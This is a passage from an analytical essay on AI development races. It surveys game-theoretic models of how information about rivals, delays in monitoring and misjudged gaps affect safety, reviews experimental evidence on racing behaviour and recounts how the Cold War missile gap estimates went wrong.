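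Gan instead gives each laboratory its own compute, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that one company's credible commitment to go slowly can lead competitors to slow down too. In Gan's baseline, however, rivals do not respond to a small act of restraint and only partly follow a large one, so a rule that binds every laboratory achieves far more.

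The first mover does not always have a strong advantage, however. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci show in *AI Safety and Competition* that such an advantage can push firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait too long because they hope to learn from a rival's experiments. A laboratory can learn from a rival's mistakes only if it can see those mistakes.

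## Does watching a rival's progress help both sides slow down?

In the models that compare private and public information, each racer sets its precautions once and cannot react to what its rival does. A real race lasts for years, and racers can watch each other and change course. What each racer sees, and how soon, affects whether either is willing to slow down.

### A patent race with delayed news

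Economists studied delays of this kind in patent races long before they studied AI. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms that must each complete a fixed number of research steps, with a patent going to the first to finish. In each period a firm can do nothing, take one step, or sprint, taking two steps at more than twice the cost of one. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has done more research wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. Neither firm sees what the other did until the period ends, so the delay in observing a rival is the length of one period.

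A laggard that is two or more steps behind gives up, because even if it sprinted, it would still be behind when the leader noticed. The leader then finishes at the cheap pace of one step per period. A laggard only one step behind may stay in, because it can catch up before the leader reacts. Suppose the patent is worth 20, one step costs 1, a sprint costs 3 and the leader has one step left. In equilibrium, the laggard sprints 20% of the time and otherwise quits. The leader can't tell which it will do, so it sprints 70% of the time. Firms that are level and near the finish both sprint.

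If news travels twice as fast, the laggard competes only when it is half a step behind or less. As the delay approaches zero, even a tiny lead makes the laggard quit, and only firms that are exactly level still compete. Watching a rival calms this race by convincing one side that it has lost. A laggard that might overtake through a lucky discovery has less reason to quit. Fudenberg and colleagues also find that a more valuable patent lengthens the stretch over which firms compete. The race carries no shared danger, since haste wastes money but cannot ruin the winner.

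### When both firms can see a stop

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* adds the risk of disaster. Two equal firms improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, depends on the more advanced firm's technology and generally rises as that technology improves. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

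At a low hazard, each firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does, but at a high hazard it wants to stop, provided its rival stops too. Only the low-hazard stage fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player gains by racing even if the other side stops. Journalists often apply that term to the laboratories' problem, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but the laboratories' leaders describe something that sounds more like the high-hazard stage. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

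The race ends when two firms are level and neither would go on alone. Suppose another month of work would raise all of a firm's future profits by 5%. The firm goes on if that month carries a 3% chance of ending those profits, but stops if the chance is 6%. The ceiling is the point where the risk equals the gain.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the ceiling in any equilibrium. Once one firm stops there, the other gains nothing by continuing alone, so it stops too. Because both firms know this in advance, either can stop at the ceiling, confident that its rival will follow immediately and end the danger. Continuing would add more risk than profit. The same argument applies to more than two firms, as long as they can all see one another.

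The ceiling isn't especially safe. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 25% a year. If they advance together, each gains 25% a year, so under a binding agreement they would stop when the hazard reached 25% a year. Without an agreement, each firm compares the hazard with the 50% it gains from its own progress, so they continue until the hazard reaches 50% a year.

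### When news of a stop arrives late

If each firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay, a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival has stopped or is still racing. A firm that stops first loses profit while its rival, unaware of the stop, keeps advancing, so the danger continues.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an extreme hazard, where racing leads to disaster after an average of one year, if the unit of time is a year. Stopping together is worth ten years of current profit to each firm. Racing forever is worth about 1.2 years of profit, and stopping while the rival never stops is worth about 0.7.

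If one firm stops first and its rival stops as soon as it notices, the first firm gets about 4.7 years of profit when noticing takes one year on average. If the average delay is longer than 15 years, stopping first is worth less than racing. There is then an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, even though both would be far better off stopping. Equilibria in which both stop still exist, so a long delay makes endless racing possible but not inevitable. The threshold is as high as 15 years in this example only because racing is so deadly. It is lower if the hazard is lower, firms are more impatient or progress is more profitable.

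With faster news, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example, but each would like to stop second. A firm that keeps going until it hears that its rival has stopped ends up slightly ahead, so both may wait past the ceiling. The reward for outlasting a rival is only the extra profit a firm can build up before the news arrives, so it shrinks with the delay. But each extra month of joint racing hurts a firm about as much however fast news travels, so neither will hold out long for a small reward. Fudenberg and Koh prove that once news is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the delay. In this example, their general proof applies only if the average delay is less than about 20 days.

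### When each suspects that the other will never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would rather stop than face ruin. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a "crazy" rival that never stops, whatever it sees. A real firm might behave this way because it doesn't believe in the danger. In the model, trust is the probability that the rival is rational.

Rational firms can stop in two ways. One can stop first and hope that the other notices and follows, or both can stop on a date when each expects the other to stop, without waiting for proof. Faster news about a rival encourages a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also makes it harder for both to stop on an expected date, because a firm loses less by racing past that date, checking whether its rival has stopped, and only then stopping itself.

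The outcome depends on the level of trust:

- With low trust, no firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- With medium trust, rational firms can stop together immediately, but racing forever is also an equilibrium because neither will go first.
- With high trust, going first pays unless the rival is likely enough to stop anyway. Two rational firms may still race forever, but there is an upper limit on the chance of this, and doubling the odds of rationality cuts that limit to a quarter.

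Faster news shifts the boundaries between these zones. In the same example, let each firm give its rival only about an 8% chance of being rational:

| Average delay | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | They can stop together on an expected date, but may also race forever |
| 7 months to 2.3 years | They never stop |
| Less than 7 months | They may gain by going first. With a delay of one month, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 38% |

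When the delay falls from 2.3 years to one year, the value of checking on a rational rival before stopping rises from about 5.1 to 6.9 years of profit. Stopping on the expected date is still worth 10, but checking also protects a firm from stopping alone beside a rival that never will, and the firm thinks there is a 92% chance that it faces such a rival. That protection now outweighs the profit lost by checking, so every rational firm would rather check, and none of them stops. Once the delay is less than seven months, a rational rival would follow so soon that stopping first is worth the risk.

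If each firm gives its rival less than about a 5% chance of being rational, even instant news of the rival's progress does not help. The thresholds depend on the values chosen, and they are low in this example because racing is almost suicidal. But a modest improvement in monitoring can still do harm if it destroys cooperation that relied on an expected date and leaves monitoring too slow to let one side go first.

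### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models a less drastic remedy than permanent stopping, the slower pace of development that Amodei called for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Two firms can each choose any speed up to a maximum and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutional readiness, advances at a fixed rate below the firms' maximum speed. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, the danger depends on how far above it the more advanced firm is, and a pause doesn't end the danger until the threshold catches up. Pacing means advancing at the same speed as the threshold.

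Whether firms pace depends on how the hazard from racing compares with the profit from going faster. Suppose the threshold moves at half the top speed, and a year of progress at top speed raises a firm's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 15%. Each firm then gains a net 5% a year if both race and 2.5% if both pace. If the hazard from racing is below the difference, 2.5% a year, firms will not keep pacing. If it is above 10%, a firm would slow down for a while even if its rival always raced, so constant racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. Between 2.5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

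In the pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead. If it is at the safety threshold, it can pace while the laggard races to catch up, and then both pace. This makes sense for the leader only if it expects the laggard to slow down once it catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two level firms that both pace each earn 0.40 per unit of their initial profit. If the rival never slows down, a leader that paces earns 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing, so it races. Firms also need to start pacing early. If their technology is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up so much growth, and facing danger for so long, that they keep racing.

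Those results assume that each firm sees the other's progress as it happens. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed time before deploying it, and that rivals learn nothing about the model until it is deployed. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can develop at top speed throughout that time. If the lag is six months and the threshold moves at half the top speed, the firm gains three months' worth of top-speed progress before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap.

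The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on the hazard. With the profit figures above, a discount rate of 10% a year and a constant hazard above the threshold, the formula gives a limit of about 11 months if the hazard is 3% a year and about seven years if it is 6%. At 10% or more, pacing can survive any lag, because a secret lead is not worth the danger. Hidden progress therefore does the most damage when the hazard is moderate. Racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag, so prompt news makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

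Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest an "embedded evaluator", an outside organisation such as METR that tracks research from inside the laboratory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists evaluators with employee-like access among the principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November.

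### Knowing a rival's level and seeing its restraint

These findings are compatible with the earlier warning that public knowledge can make a race more dangerous, because the two concern different kinds of knowledge. In the earlier models, racers learn only how capable a rival is. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms start level and advance at the same speed, so a firm learns only whether a rival has stopped, and it learns this while it still has time to respond.

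A single measurement of a rival's capability shows only the gap between the two sides, but frequent measurements also show how fast the rival is advancing. This is how the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can tell whether a rival is pacing itself. A laboratory could also show restraint without revealing how capable its best model is, for example by letting an inspector confirm that it has halted its training runs. When Anthropic proposed international coordination in June 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the aim was to let laboratories verify that their rivals had stopped or slowed.

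In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a lead brings in more profit but never wins the race, so a firm that discovers a rival's cheating can still limit the damage. The patent race and the earlier safety models have a prize for coming first. If a few months of hidden progress were enough to win that prize, even a reliable response to cheating would come too late. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models also know each other's starting positions, so the results cannot show whether the benefit of seeing a rival hold back would outweigh the harm of discovering that the race is close.

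The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* depends on firms being unable to restart after they stop and on the danger ending when development does. If firms can restart, the threat of doing so may push a race past the ceiling, though it may also lead both to stop earlier. If powerful systems remain dangerous after work stops, firms compare their gains with the growth of the hazard rather than its level. Firms that already face a high risk have less left to protect and may race for longer. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* drops both assumptions, but it assumes that safety improves at a steady rate whatever the firms do.

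### When the players are states

The companies in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models care only about their own lost profits. A government that also counts the harm to its citizens has more reason to hold back.

In both models, the more a player suffers from its rival's progress, the easier it is to sustain restraint, because the player gains less when both race. In the earlier models, by contrast, greater enmity made racers less careful. Still, hostility may also make a state value its own progress more, which strengthens the temptation to race.

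Detection is harder between states. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Even after detection, governments can take months to agree on a response. A slow response discourages a state from stopping first as much as slow detection does.

Trust may also be scarcer. If Washington is almost certain that Beijing would never stop, or Beijing thinks the same of Washington, better monitoring alone will not persuade either to stop first. With a little more trust, somewhat better intelligence could do harm by tempting both to wait for proof that the other has stopped. States can also respond to cheating in ways other than racing. Fudenberg and Koh point to proposals for sustaining US-China cooperation through threats to sabotage or destroy a rival's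 data centres. Such threats could deter cheating, but a government that wrongly believed its rival had cheated might carry them out.

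## What happens when a racer misjudges the gap?

The racers in the models so far may lack information, but they never believe anything false. To see what a false belief does, we can put one into the public-information formula, in which the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. Armstrong and colleagues note that information about capabilities could be "uncertain and fuzzy", but they don't model it. The worked examples here are illustrations that use their formula, not their results.

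### A leader that misjudges its lead

When enmity is 1, the leader uses its whole lead for precautions. If full precautions would delay it by a year, a lead of 0.8 is nearly ten months and a lead of 0.2 is about ten weeks.

Suppose an alarmed leader has a lead of 0.8 but believes it is 0.2. It chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80% instead of the 20% it would have been with an accurate belief. The leader gains nothing from the extra risk, because it finishes more than seven months ahead even against a laggard that takes no precautions.

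Suppose a complacent leader has a lead of 0.2 but believes it is 0.8. It chooses a safety level of 0.8, which lets the laggard overtake. If the laggard knows about the mistake, it can win with a safety level just under 0.6, for a 40% chance of disaster. That is half the 80% chance there would have been if the leader had judged its lead correctly.

If the laggard doesn't know about the mistake, it expects the leader to choose 0.2 and expects to lose. It takes no precautions, as in the original equilibrium. But here it wins, so disaster is certain.

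| True lead | Believed lead | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | Leader | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Just under 0.6 (knows of the mistake) | Laggard | About 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 (does not know) | Laggard | 100% |

A leader that slightly overestimates its lead can make the race more dangerous than one that greatly overestimates it. A laggard that knows about the mistake can win with a safety level just below the size of the leader's error. If the leader thinks its lead of 0.2 is 0.3, the laggard has to cut its safety to just under 0.1 to win, and the chance of disaster is about 90%. The mistake makes the race safer only if the leader thinks its lead is more than double its true size.

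Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. With a true lead of 0.5, an accurate leader runs a 50% risk. If it believes the lead is 0.3, the risk is 70%. If it believes the lead is 0.7, a laggard that knows of the mistake wins by choosing a safety level just under 0.2, and the risk is about 80%. A leader equally likely to make either mistake faces an average risk of about 75%, even though its estimates are right on average.

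These results are stark partly because the higher score always wins. If luck mattered as much as Gan estimates it does for commercial AI laboratories, and both racers kept the safety levels in the last row of the table, the complacent leader would still win about 37% of the time, and the chance of disaster would be about 71%.

### A laggard that misjudges how far behind it is

When enmity is 1 and the leader is well informed, the laggard's beliefs don't affect the outcome, because the laggard can do no better than tie. With lower enmity, the leader takes more precautions than its lead can offset, so it could be overtaken if the laggard misjudges the gap.

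In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the laggard thinks it is only 0.1 behind, it expects the leader to choose a safety level of 0.2 and sets its own at 0.1. It then overtakes the leader by accident, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

A laggard that thinks it is 0.4 behind expects a more careful leader and sets its safety at 0.4. It loses, and the risk stays at 60%. If the laggard instead gives up hope and quits, the leader could take every precaution without losing, but it will still choose 0.4 unless it finds out that its rival has quit.

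A laggard has good reason to hold back when it is unsure how far behind it is. A well-informed leader sets its safety so that the laggard gains nothing by overtaking, whatever the gap. Suppose the laggard thinks the gap could be 0.1 or 0.3. If it is 0.3, letting the leader win is worth 0.3 to the laggard, while winning with a safety level of 0.1 is worth only 0.1. Cutting safety as if the gap were small could therefore leave the laggard worse off than losing.

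Real laggards may be more desperate than this. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time and decide when to deploy it. A laggard with little chance of winning waits, but a hostile laggard with a reasonable chance may deploy the most powerful version it can build. In one of the paper's examples, that version carries an 11% chance of disaster, while evenly matched states deploy a version they understand better, with a 1% chance.

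Overestimating a rival could lead a nearly level state to gamble as if it were behind. A larger overestimate could make it give up. This is an inference from the model, because its states always see each other's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and colleagues for the claim that overestimating a rival may lead a state to invest too much in capability and increase the risk. The 2022 model fits that claim only if the state still thinks it can win.

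### Misjudging what a rival wants

A racer can also be wrong about its rival's intentions. The best-known account of such errors is the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) contrasts two ways they can lead to war. In the spiral model, two states exaggerate each other's hostility even though they could settle their differences. Each relies on threats to protect itself, which the other takes as evidence of hostility. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight, and the others' attempts to compromise may encourage it.

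Concessions can calm a spiral but embolden an aggressor, so the right policy depends on what the rival wants. Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, for several reasons:

- Leaders with peaceful intentions assume that others can see this. When American troops advanced towards the Yalu River, on China's border with Korea, Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought China would not intervene because it understood that the United States was no threat.
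- They tend to see threats in actions that an outsider would consider at least partly cooperative. Jervis gives the example of how Secretary of State John Foster Dulles viewed Soviet arms cuts in the mid-1950s.
- Threatening acts attract more attention than cooperative ones. The Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War made little impression on American leaders.

In the race formula, the leader's safety level depends partly on how badly it thinks the laggard wants to stop it from winning, so an error about this enmity could affect safety. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4 and the laggard's enmity is 0.5. With accurate beliefs, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, for a 20% risk. If it thinks the laggard's enmity is 1, it chooses 0.4, for a 60% risk. If it also thinks its lead is only 0.2, it chooses 0.2, and the risk reaches 80%.

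The formula covers only one round of choices, but in a spiral the rival reacts. A laggard that sees the leader rushing may conclude that the leader wants to dominate it, and the laggard's enmity may rise from 0.5 to 1. The leader's initially mistaken estimate of the laggard's hostility would then be correct.

States also misjudge military strength, sometimes in the opposite direction. Jervis cites the historian Geoffrey Blainey's finding that states are often too optimistic about their military chances when war breaks out. Jervis thinks this optimism is especially dangerous when a state sees little hope of a diplomatic settlement and expects its military position to get worse. He suggests that leaders who think they face an intolerable future may exaggerate their chances of immediate victory to convince themselves that they have a way out.

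### When it is prudent to assume the worst

Overestimating a rival can seem to risk only wasted money when leaders fail to see how their own defensive measures could look threatening. Jervis cites the example of Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson and later an assistant secretary of defense, who argued in the 1970s that the United States should build more arms if it was in doubt about Soviet intentions. Perle reasoned that the country would need the arms if the Soviets were aggressive, and would only have wasted some money if they weren't.

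In an AI race, guarding against a misjudged gap also reduces safety. Suppose a leader with an enmity of 1 doesn't know whether its lead is 0.2 or 0.8, and its rival will overtake if it can. If the leader assumes the worst, it always wins, but with a safety level of only 0.2, so its expected payoff is 0.2. If it assumes the best, its payoff is 0.8 when it is right and zero when it is wrong. So assuming the worst is better only if the leader thinks there is less than a one in four chance that its lead is 0.8.

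The same threshold applies to the chance of disaster if a rival that overtakes the leader will take no precautions. But if the rival takes as many precautions as it can while still winning, assuming the best is always safer in this example. The chance of disaster is 20% or about 40% if the leader assumes the best, depending on the true lead, and 80% if it assumes the worst. A government that thinks defeat would be a catastrophe may still prefer to assume the worst, but it has to take the added danger into account.

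A rival may also really be hostile. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* models the hawks' view that arms races come from a conflict of interest combined with uncertainty about whether at least one side can bear the strain of higher military spending. The model supports the common criticism that arms control is hard to achieve when it is most needed. Jervis also warns that growing tension does not prove that either side has misread the other. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly serious threats before Pearl Harbor, but in his view these mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Japan would risk defeat to keep its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept that dominance.

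Governments can't remove the uncertainty, so Jervis advises them to choose policies that won't fail disastrously if their assumptions are wrong. Such policies combine firmness with reassurance, though he admits that neither leaders nor academics have fully worked out how to combine the two.

Better information about a rival's thinking could also help. Jervis cites the historian Robert Seton-Watson, who thought that reading the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured even the most anti-Russian members of Disraeli's cabinet. But a government that knows its rival is reading its messages can use them to deceive. Secretly obtained evidence may be more convincing, and Jervis suggests that both superpowers might gain if Soviet spying convinced Moscow that American motives were defensive.

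### How people behaved in an experimental AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han studied how people react to a gap they can see. Their 338 players chose between Safe development and faster Unsafe development. In each round, the two players in a pair earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

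The player who had advanced furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Even in the 90% version, players had a strong incentive to take a little risk. Against a rival that always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe just once in a nine-round race would win the whole prize instead of half, with only a 10% chance of a setback.

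Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% version and 56% in each of the others. The data supported neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions, one about the maximum risk and one about players' willingness to gamble in a separate task. They added the 10% version after seeing that players behaved differently from the original model.

The table shows how strongly two circumstances predicted an Unsafe choice. Positive numbers mean Unsafe was more likely, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

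| Analysis | Rival's last choice was Unsafe | Each extra step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects only | +0.863 (p < 0.001) | +0.106 (p < 0.1) |
| Effects may depend on each other | +0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| Same, with the player's first choice included | +0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered type of analysis | +0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

The coefficients are changes in log-odds. A coefficient of 0.607 means that a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. A coefficient of −0.296 means that each extra step ahead cut the odds by about a quarter. In the last three rows, the coefficients for the rival's choice apply when the player had just chosen Safe, and those for position apply when both players had just chosen Safe.

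The effect of the rival's choice is positive in every analysis, though it narrowly misses significance in the preregistered type of analysis. The effect of position is less robust and reverses in the simplest analysis, where players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

The rules of the game may explain that reversal. Players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival, and a one-step lead meant two more Unsafe choices. If some players simply liked Unsafe, they would tend to be ahead and to choose it again. The researchers caution that their figures are associations and do not isolate the effect of one round on the next.

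Players always saw both sides' progress, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding it would have made them more careful, or what they would have done if they had misjudged the gap. Removing the progress display would not have been enough to hide the gap, since players saw every move and could have added them up. The experiment also differed from the race models in that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI disaster in the models hurts everyone.

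### Experiments that vary what people know about their rank

Experiments with rankings come closer to testing secrecy. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, studied investment decisions by 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Rankings led underperforming professionals to take more risk. A later paper, *Social motives and risk taking in investment decisions*, notes that these rankings were anonymous and had no effect on pay. Students took more risk only when their pay depended on how they compared with others.

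Knowing they were behind was enough to encourage the professionals to gamble, which suggests that hiding a laggard's position might make it more careful. The students' results suggest that the prize matters more for some people. AI developers have both a ranking and a prize, so hiding the ranking would remove only one reason to gamble. Investors also don't share the danger of each other's bets, as racers do in the models.

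Knowing their rank can also change how hard people work, and effort affects speed in a race. *Rank Incentives* reports a three-year randomised trial with salespeople who already knew their rank and earned commission only on their own sales. When the company stopped telling them their rank, their sales rose by 11%. By contrast, *Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Performance by Ranking Employees* found in an experiment that ranking students and full-time employees improved their performance, especially among those less averse to risk. If AI developers reacted like the salespeople, hiding the gap could speed up the race even if it made laggards less willing to take risks.

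## How did the United States come to believe in a missile gap?

The missile gap was the mistaken belief that the United States was falling behind the Soviet Union in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In mid-1961, when some American officials expected the danger to be greatest, the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers. Former CIA analysts Bird and Bird conclude in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the United States was ahead by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

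Historians can follow the mistake in detail because the government has declassified the main estimates, but the record is still incomplete. David (2020) pieced together the early history of American missile intelligence from declassified papers, but most documents from that period remained secret.

### The bomber gap

An earlier scare, over bombers, had followed much the same course. By 1954 the Soviet Union had built a prototype of a long-range jet bomber that Americans called the Bison. At an air show in Moscow on 13 July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons flying past in three groups. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they showed. In a 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, the American intelligence agencies jointly predicted that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

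The fly-past may have been a trick. In the popular account, the first ten Bisons flew out of sight, turned round and came back with eight more. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in his 1983 history of nuclear strategy, which Bird and Bird reprint in part, that some analysts later suspected the same planes had flown past twice, but nobody ever confirmed it. A second error began in July 1956, when a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, photographed 30 Bisons at a base near Leningrad. Analysts multiplied that figure by the number of Soviet bomber bases, but the other bases had no Bisons.

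Kaplan puts more weight on how the Air Force estimated Soviet bomber production. The Air Force worked out the floor space of the Bison factory in Moscow from captured German aerial photographs, then assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster with practice, and that a second factory would follow. It also assumed that Moscow wanted to be able to strike a wide range of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers, so its estimate of what the Soviets could build matched what it assumed they wanted.

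CIA economists under Edward Proctor tested this against the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. The Air Force assumed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten, but the tail numbers in photographs ended only in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34. That meant the factory built them in batches of five, and had built about half as many as the Air Force thought. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. Before they settled this, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, and the agencies agreed that the Soviets had decided to build missiles instead. They dropped the high bomber forecasts but kept the underlying assumption that the Soviets wanted a large force to attack the United States.

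### Sputnik and the number 500

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. In November the Gaither Committee, which President Eisenhower had appointed, finished a secret report on American defences. The report warned that a surprise attack could destroy the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, the core of the American nuclear force, before they took off. It soon became a subject of public debate.

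In December the agencies issued a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), which suggested that the Soviet programme might be on a "crash" basis. It predicted that the Soviets would probably have up to ten prototype missiles by mid-1959 at the latest, and could have 100 about a year after the first ten and 500 within two or three years. At the time, the United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

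Nobody had evidence that the Soviets were building 500 missiles. Kaplan says Air Force intelligence had essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the old number. The December estimate used 500 as an arbitrary definition of a "substantial" force. The next full estimate, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, repeated the figures in August 1958. In a footnote, the agencies explained that they had chosen the numbers arbitrarily to measure Soviet capacity, not to estimate likely stockpiles. They had estimated how soon the Soviets could have 500 missiles if they tried, but next to the plan for 65 Atlas missiles, this looked like a forecast of overwhelming Soviet superiority.

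The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged that reading. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, reports that Proctor and his colleague Roland Inlow accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Inlow's branch had found only limited new evidence on Soviet ICBMs the winter before.

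### Too few tests

The first sign that the forecast of Soviet missiles was wrong was the small number of tests. By the summer of 1958, American sensors had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, heard from contacts in the Air Force that there had been many more. He told Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former Secretary of the Air Force, and in August the two men took the claim to Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. Lanphier argued that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use, so the count of six had to be wrong if the Soviets were going to have 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960. His reasoning was sound, but the error was in the forecast. An interagency committee looked for missing tests, found none, and guessed that his sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

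A panel of missile experts that advised the CIA had counted ten Soviet missile tests by November 1958 and expected a total of 30 to 40 by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, there had been 25. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, and the agencies gave up the idea that it was a crash programme.

The intelligence agencies' next forecast, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (Office of the Historian), came out in February 1960 and was lower. This looked politically suspicious. A year earlier, the Secretary of Defense had told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor now said there was no gap, and explained that the agencies had begun to estimate what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. At a hostile Senate hearing, Dulles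 insisted that the change also reflected new evidence.

The table compares the main forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts later found the Soviets had deployed, as Parkinson and Potter report them. The figures in the first two rows are for missiles, and the rest are for launchers.

| Estimate | Date forecast | Main or CIA figure | Air Force | Army and Navy | Launchers later found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
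| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 500 possible | No separate figure | No separate figure | 4 to 38 |
| August 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 possible | No separate figure | No separate figure | 4 (mid-1961), 38 (mid-1962) |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | About 140 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | Same as main | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | Between the services' figures | About 200 | About 50 | 4 |
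| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 in mid-1961 | Same as main | 4 (mid-1961) |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | About 250 | Same as main | 91 |

The gap was always forecast to be a year or two away. Most of the agencies put the Soviet force at about ten missiles for January 1960, and the forecast for any given date shrank as that date approached.

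### Why the forecasts stayed high

The intelligence agencies had begun to ask what the Soviets intended to build, but they still based their forecasts partly on what Soviet factories could produce. In February 1960 they based the low end of their forecast on the assumed output of one missile plant and the high end on that of two, though nobody had seen either plant produce missiles at that rate.

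American analysts also misread the Soviet missile tests. The first Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed a railway and extensive support equipment, and used a super-cold fuel that could not stay in the tanks for long. The Soviets seem to have decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. But they kept testing the SS-6, which also launched their spacecraft, and the analysts took the tests as a sign that the Soviets would deploy many. Parkinson and Potter consider this inference the main flaw of the February 1960 estimate, but note that the analysts were relying on the strongest evidence they had.

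There was no evidence of deployment, but at first this proved little. In a November 1958 paper, the CIA (1958) reasoned that even a programme on its way to 500 missiles would so far have produced too little activity to detect. U-2 coverage was also thin, with only 24 missions flown over the Soviet Union. Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. The U-2s had not yet covered all the railways along which analysts expected to find missile sites.

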